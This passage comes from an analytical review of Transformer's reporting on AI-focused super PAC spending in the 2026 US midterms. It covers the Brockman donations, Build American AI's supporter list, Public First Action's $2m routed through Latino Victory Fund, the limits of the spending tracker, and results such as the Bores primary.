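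Later reporting added more about Brockman than about OpenAI's money. The $25m donation that Brockman pulled had been due in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times story that Brockman told staff on Slack in June that the couple had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) cites internal Slack messages and attributes the reversal to staff pressure. Seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance.

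In September Obsolete, Lovely's own newsletter, reviewed the case for a link between OpenAI and the network and cited no payment by the company. It wrongly dates Leamer's text to June, after OpenAI's May denials to reporters, but it helps explain why the distinction between Brockman and OpenAI matters so little in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants".

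### Build American AI's list of supporters

In the spring of 2026, Build American AI was promoting a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had bought advertisements to collect the names. The advertisements asked people to help the industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. According to data published by Google and Meta, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on them by early March, for 10 to 12 million views.

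Transformer said that advertising appeared to be the main source of the names on the list. If the advertisements produced all of them, each name cost a little over a dollar and about one view in twenty led to a sign-up. That would be a very good rate for online advertising, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere.

The article also alleged that the advertisements promised something different from what the group wanted. One advertisement said that "Congress must act now" and another asked people to support President Trump's call for "a national standard", which could easily sound like a request for stricter rules. Build American AI had published no details of such a standard, and it had campaigned to override state laws before any federal law existed to replace them. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer found on its website was the phrase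 "let's clear away unnecessary regulations" in a template for letters to legislators.

This is a good case that some of the advertising was misleading, but not that it was false. The group had been asking for a single federal standard in place of state laws, and several other advertisements openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules". Anyone who signed up after seeing one of those would have had a fair idea of what they were supporting.

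Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions. Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered, but he runs the rival network. Transformer accepted that many of the supporters were real people and questioned only how committed they were. It expected Build American AI to use the list as Stand With Crypto had used its own, to suggest that ordinary voters wanted what a few large donors wanted. Stand With Crypto's members also wrote to Congress and visited the Capitol, but the article gave no evidence on whether Build American AI's supporters would do the same.

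Other reporters found stronger evidence of disguised campaigning. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May that marketing agencies acting on behalf of Build American AI were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Lorenz had received one of the offers. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project then connected the group to two anonymous X accounts. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other posed as one of them and used violent language. Days after OpenAI's post condemned "astroturfing" (passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous public support), Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts the pair had exposed.

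### Public First Action's $2m for Manny Rutinel

The Public First Action story is the best supported of the four, because the group confirmed the payment. The cost of Build American AI's advertising is almost as well supported, since it comes from the platforms' own data, but the group's intentions are debatable. The SB 1047 article was clearly right about one of its two main claims and overconfident about the other. The OpenAI story has the weakest support for its most serious implication, that the company itself paid for the network.

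Manny Rutinel won a Democratic primary for a House seat in Colorado on 30 June. The next day Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given $2m to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund had spent $1m on advertisements for Rutinel and $1m on advertisements against his opponent, Shannon Bird. It had disclosed that spending before the vote but didn't have to name the source of the money until its next regular report, in July, so voters who checked the filings would have seen a Latino group supporting a Latino candidate.

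The advertisements that Transformer found on Google and Meta dealt with immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and did not appear to focus on Rutinel's views on AI. One attacked Bird over a vote on police cooperation with immigration officers. Fairshake had also campaigned for crypto by advertising on other issues, and in this race the method benefited a group that favours AI safeguards.

Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the $2m and said he expected the fund to report it. He argued that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that the fund chose the advertisements. That may well be true, although the fund spent exactly as much on the race as it received. Latino Victory Fund and Rutinel's campaign did not respond.

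The arrangement was legal because the disclosure rules allow the gift and the delay in reporting it. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told Transformer that sending money through an established PAC was relatively uncommon, but compared it to "pop up PACs", which people create shortly before a vote so that donors' names become public only afterwards. Transformer had described the tactics to her without naming the groups, so her answer did not depend on which side of the AI debate was involved.

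The timing does not prove that secrecy was the purpose. Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, months before the advertisements ran, and it could probably campaign more effectively than an AI group in a district that is 40% Latino. But Public First also had a reason to keep quiet. The New York Times had reported that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, was discouraging the big AI groups from spending on this race.

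The transfer hid only some of the AI money supporting Rutinel. His campaign took more than $250,000 from people who work at AI companies, including over $160,000 from Anthropic employees, and a group funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent a further $976,000 supporting him. The $2m may not have decided the result, since he had been the favourite in prediction markets since December.

Public First had also sent money through another PAC to support Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, in his run for Congress. That arrangement was public well before election day, which was Transformer's strongest evidence that Public First could have been more open.

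## The spending tracker, the 2026 elections and use by other media

### How the tracker works

Most election spending is public because super PACs have to report it. In March 2026, in the week of the first primaries, Transformer launched the AI Campaign Finance Tracker, a website that collects these reports for AI-focused committees. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, a program downloads new filings from the FEC every six hours. It takes donors and payments from the committees' regular reports, and independent expenditures from the faster reports due close to a vote. If a donation went through an intermediary, the program looks for the final recipient. If a committee amends a report, the new version replaces the old one.

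The tracker follows only the committees Transformer has chosen, using filings, news reports and company disclosures. Transformer promised in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* that its journalists would verify every addition. Such totals are still easy to get wrong. The article's text says AI groups had raised more than $175m as of February, but a correction dated 10 March gives $125m.

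The tracker labels each committee "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". Both labels are flattering to the groups they describe, and Leading the Future used "pro-innovation" for its own candidates when it launched. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) objects that the labels hide real differences. "Pro-safety" covers Public First, which supports candidates in both parties, but also Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mainly try to defeat politicians they associate with the AI industry. The labels are also a poor guide to what voters saw. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found Leading the Future's Democratic arm praising a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

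Donors to committees have to name their employers, and the tracker groups the different spellings of each company's name. The super PAC Public First had raised $4.91m by the end of September, according to its page on the tracker (Transformer, *Public First*, 2026). About $3.15m of this came from people who listed Anthropic as their employer. Another $1m came from Public First Action, whose own donors are mostly unknown.

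Grouping gifts by employer can make personal money look like company money. White introduced a separate tracker covering both AI and crypto in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. Its chart of the largest spenders lists $37.6m under OpenAI, although OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC. The figure presumably consists of gifts from OpenAI's executives.

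### What the tracker can miss

The FEC covers only federal elections, so the tracker does too. This leaves a large gap, because states have passed most of the AI laws that the two networks are fighting over. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) described heavy spending by both sides, and Meta has set up its own committees for state races.

The tracker can also miss federal money that passes through a group not on Transformer's list. For example, Public First Action's $2m for Manny Rutinel went through Latino Victory Fund, which few people would think to list as an AI committee.

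The tracker updates every six hours, but its fundraising totals can be out of date because fundraising reports lag. On 1 December, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) still showed no money raised by Leading the Future's pro-data-centre super PAC, although the PAC had already spent $2.51m on one Senate race.

Totals are therefore hard to compare unless they come with a date and a scope. In mid-April, the front page of the tracker showed $11.71m in spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $8.15m from the pro-innovation side and $3.56m from the pro-safety side (Transformer, 2026). By 6 November, according to Gage, the tracker's total was $72.3m and the pro-safety side had overtaken the pro-innovation side, with $44.4m to $27.9m. White's tracker showed $79m at about the same time, probably because it follows a different list of committees. Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180m is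 much higher because it counts donations, including those to non-profits, and much of that money had not been spent on races.

In mid-October Transformer reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4m. Three weeks later the tracker showed a lower total for the whole pro-innovation side, even though the network had kept spending. The October figure may have included costs other than independent expenditures.

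### The March primaries and the trouble with win rates

Veronica Irwin used the first results to compare the two networks' strategies. Transformer reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and both won easily. It also spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won her North Carolina primary by five points. Public First entered closer races. All three of its Texas candidates went to run-offs, and its Democratic arm spent $1.62m supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won. Irwin concluded that Leading the Future was claiming "sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First was giving up easy victories to spend where the money might matter. She wasn't sure which approach was cleverer, since an unbroken run of wins can frighten politicians even if the money didn't affect the results.

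The contrast held in March but soon weakened, as Irwin had expected. Guardrails Alliance's website about Leading the Future's donors (2026) lists $1.43m spent supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in Illinois. Leading the Future had also started attacking Alex Bores in a crowded New York primary, where success was far from certain.

The crypto industry's results show how misleading a win rate can be. A spokesman for Fairshake, the network that Leading the Future copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the safe races from the competitive ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5m went to candidates who lost. If the money had had no effect and each competitive race had been a coin toss,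 Fairshake would have expected to win nine of the 18, and its overall win rate would still have been about 90%.

A low win rate doesn't prove that spending failed either, because a group that enters only close races will lose many of them even if its advertisements win over some voters. Foushee's result is therefore more interesting than Gober's, but she was a sitting member of Congress and might have won without the $1.62m.

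### The Bores primary

The largest test was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. When Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and Scott Wiener entered their races for Congress, Hashim wrote in *The AI midterms have already begun* that their campaigns would test whether supporting AI safety would get a candidate "crushed by tech company money" or attract grassroots support. Bores raised $1.2m on his first day.

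In March both networks gave Transformer polls suggesting that their advertisements were working. Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's had Bores on 11%, behind Jack Schlossberg on 23%, and Lasher on 6%. A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also had Schlossberg ahead and Bores on 11%. Prediction markets strongly favoured Lasher, who won in June, with Bores second.

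By then the networks had spent roughly nine times as much as in early March. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives the most complete breakdown, but the published figures vary a good deal:

| Date of figures (2026) | For Bores | Against Bores | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $602,208 | $1.95m | Transformer, both networks |
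| Before the June primary | $3.49m | $6.31m | White, the networks' Democratic arms |
| Through May | $4.16m | $2.86m | Guardrails Alliance, "AI-aligned" PACs |
| Late October | $21.3m for and against combined | | Sledge, both networks |
| Early November | about $15m | over $8.1m | Stan, both networks |

White and Guardrails Alliance both used FEC data but disagreed about which side had spent more. Guardrails Alliance's figure for spending against Bores was probably out of date. Stan's two figures add up to about $23m, more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the $15m figure is rounded or includes an allied group.

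Leading the Future set out to stop Bores, and he lost. Transformer argued in October that this was "hardly a win", because Lasher had since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. That is a good point about policy, but the attack was also meant to warn other politicians, which it could do whoever won. However, Public First spent almost twice as much helping Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, which makes the warning less frightening. Bores told The Intercept, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

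This money may not have changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite in March, before most of it was spent, and by White's count he had $7.64m in outside support before the primary. The loss was still expensive for Public First, whose $15m was about a third of all the pro-safety spending the tracker had recorded by early November.

### Leading the Future from launch to defeat

In August 2025 Transformer wrote that Leading the Future's opening $100m would make it one of the biggest spenders in congressional elections, but by mid-October 2026 Hashim and Irwin were describing the network as "in dire straits". It had reported no new donations in the third quarter, and most of the roughly $4.65m in spending it had disclosed over the previous month went to uncompetitive races, including $200,000 for Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Its opponents were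 spending more. Tomorrow Together had announced $4m, and Public First had just given another $3m to a super PAC supporting Wiener.

Hashim thought Leading the Future had driven away one party's donors by helping the other party, and that Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane had underestimated how angry OpenAI's staff would be. But he mostly blamed the network's policies. It had campaigned to override state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard, just as voters were becoming more worried about AI.

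"Dire straits" was too strong for a network that, by Transformer's own account, still had over $20m. The Intercept put its cash at $34m, a figure Bot Mutiny also relayed. The network's problem was where to spend the money. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. This is plausible, but Leading the Future was already choosing safe races in March, so the later backlash can't fully explain its caution.

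Hashim also predicted that there would be no "big moves" before the election. When Hashim made the prediction, Building the Future had spent $400,000 on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Leading the Future's super PACs eventually spent $4.8m supporting her, according to Stan, though Gage could find only $3.2m in the tracker on 6 November. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim's prediction was about right except for this race, the network's most expensive of the general election. Stan reports that WIRED found the network spent about $10m on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20m unspent.

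The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's PACs had failed and that the safety PACs "won big". He called South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future had entered. Gage counts three, adding Aaron Flint's in Montana and Buckhout's in North Carolina, and the network lost them all, which makes its record in close races even worse than Hashim reported.

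The claim that safety PACs won big needs more qualification, because a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together targeted lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Rutinel and Wiener, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, also relayed by Stan, most Republicans backed by either side lost too.

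White was harsher, concluding that both crypto and AI lost, because most of their super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The disagreement is partly about definitions. White treats Public First as one side of a fight within the AI industry, whereas Transformer contrasts "AI industry PACs" with "safety PACs". If Anthropic's allies count as part of the industry, the $15m for Bores counts among the industry's losses.

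### Whether AI decided votes

Four days before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argued in *Was this the AI election?* that AI was a real issue but not the main one. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue most important to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But campaigns acted as though it mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. In almost half of the key battleground races, the party's House campaign arm mentioned AI and data centres in the public guidance it posts for outside groups.

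The campaigns' behaviour is useful evidence because advertising costs money, but it shows what strategists believed, and they could have been wrong. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage later found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The earlier polls, which seem to contradict this result, asked very different questions. Few people name AI when they can choose only one issue, but many will agree that it matters if a pollster asks about it directly, particularly alongside data centres, which voters connect with their electricity bills.

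After the results, Hashim repeated that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures are the clearest evidence because they were only about data centres, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. *Inside AI’s election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) called it an "uncontroversial early verdict" that AI had not decided many votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gave AI more weight and reported that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win.

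Hashim's boldest forecast was that Congress would pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that was stronger than the proposed FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models. If Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, he reasoned, they would need only four Republicans, and AI companies' money would frighten members of Congress less than before. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, so nobody can check this yet. Two days after Hashim's forecast, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) cautioned in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats had won with little agreement among themselves and that the pressure to deliver was likely to divide them.

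Transformer has since become more confident that 2028 will be the AI election. In October Hashim suggested only that it might be. In December Transformer published a series called "2028: The AI Election", whose opening essay sets out to explain why.

### Who has used the reporting

The clearest credit for Transformer's work on election money has come from advocacy groups, newsletters and researchers. Gage takes spending figures from the tracker and links to it throughout. Guardrails Alliance credits Transformer for its data on independent expenditures, which is useful publicity but not independent approval, because the group spends money against candidates backed by Leading the Future. Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, used Nathan Leamer's messages about OpenAI, but Lovely had written for Transformer.

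The larger outlets mostly counted the spending themselves or took figures from a source other than Transformer. Sledge used FEC records and independent race ratings, and Stan took the cycle's total from White. White had tracked crypto money since 2024 and said she added AI because the same consultants and investors were now paying for both campaigns. Although she launched Tech Influence Watch after Transformer's tracker, the timing doesn't suggest that she got the idea there.

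Transformer claims one effect on events. Hashim and Irwin wrote that the staff backlash behind Brockman's decision to pull a $25m donation was "reportedly fueled, at least in part" by its story about OpenAI and Leading the Future. The story may have added to the pressure but can't have started it, because OpenAI employees had confronted Lehane in May and the story came out in June.

Politicians also use Transformer to reach people who work on AI policy. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) made the Democratic case in the December series. Lori Trahan is a congresswoman and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so her argument that the midterms were a vote for AI rules is not neutral. Moran, whom Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting, made the Republican case.

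Transformer has relied on other newsrooms at least as much as they have relied on it. In its first article on Leading the Future, it drew on the Wall Street Journal for Lehane's role in the early conversations and on the New Yorker for much of its account of Fairshake. Its doubts about Bores's departure from Palantir came from Bloomberg and Politico, although Irwin added an interview with a former colleague. In October, Transformer used Politico's report of Ron Conway's regret and Semafor's story about Brockman's donation, and added figures from the latest FEC filings.
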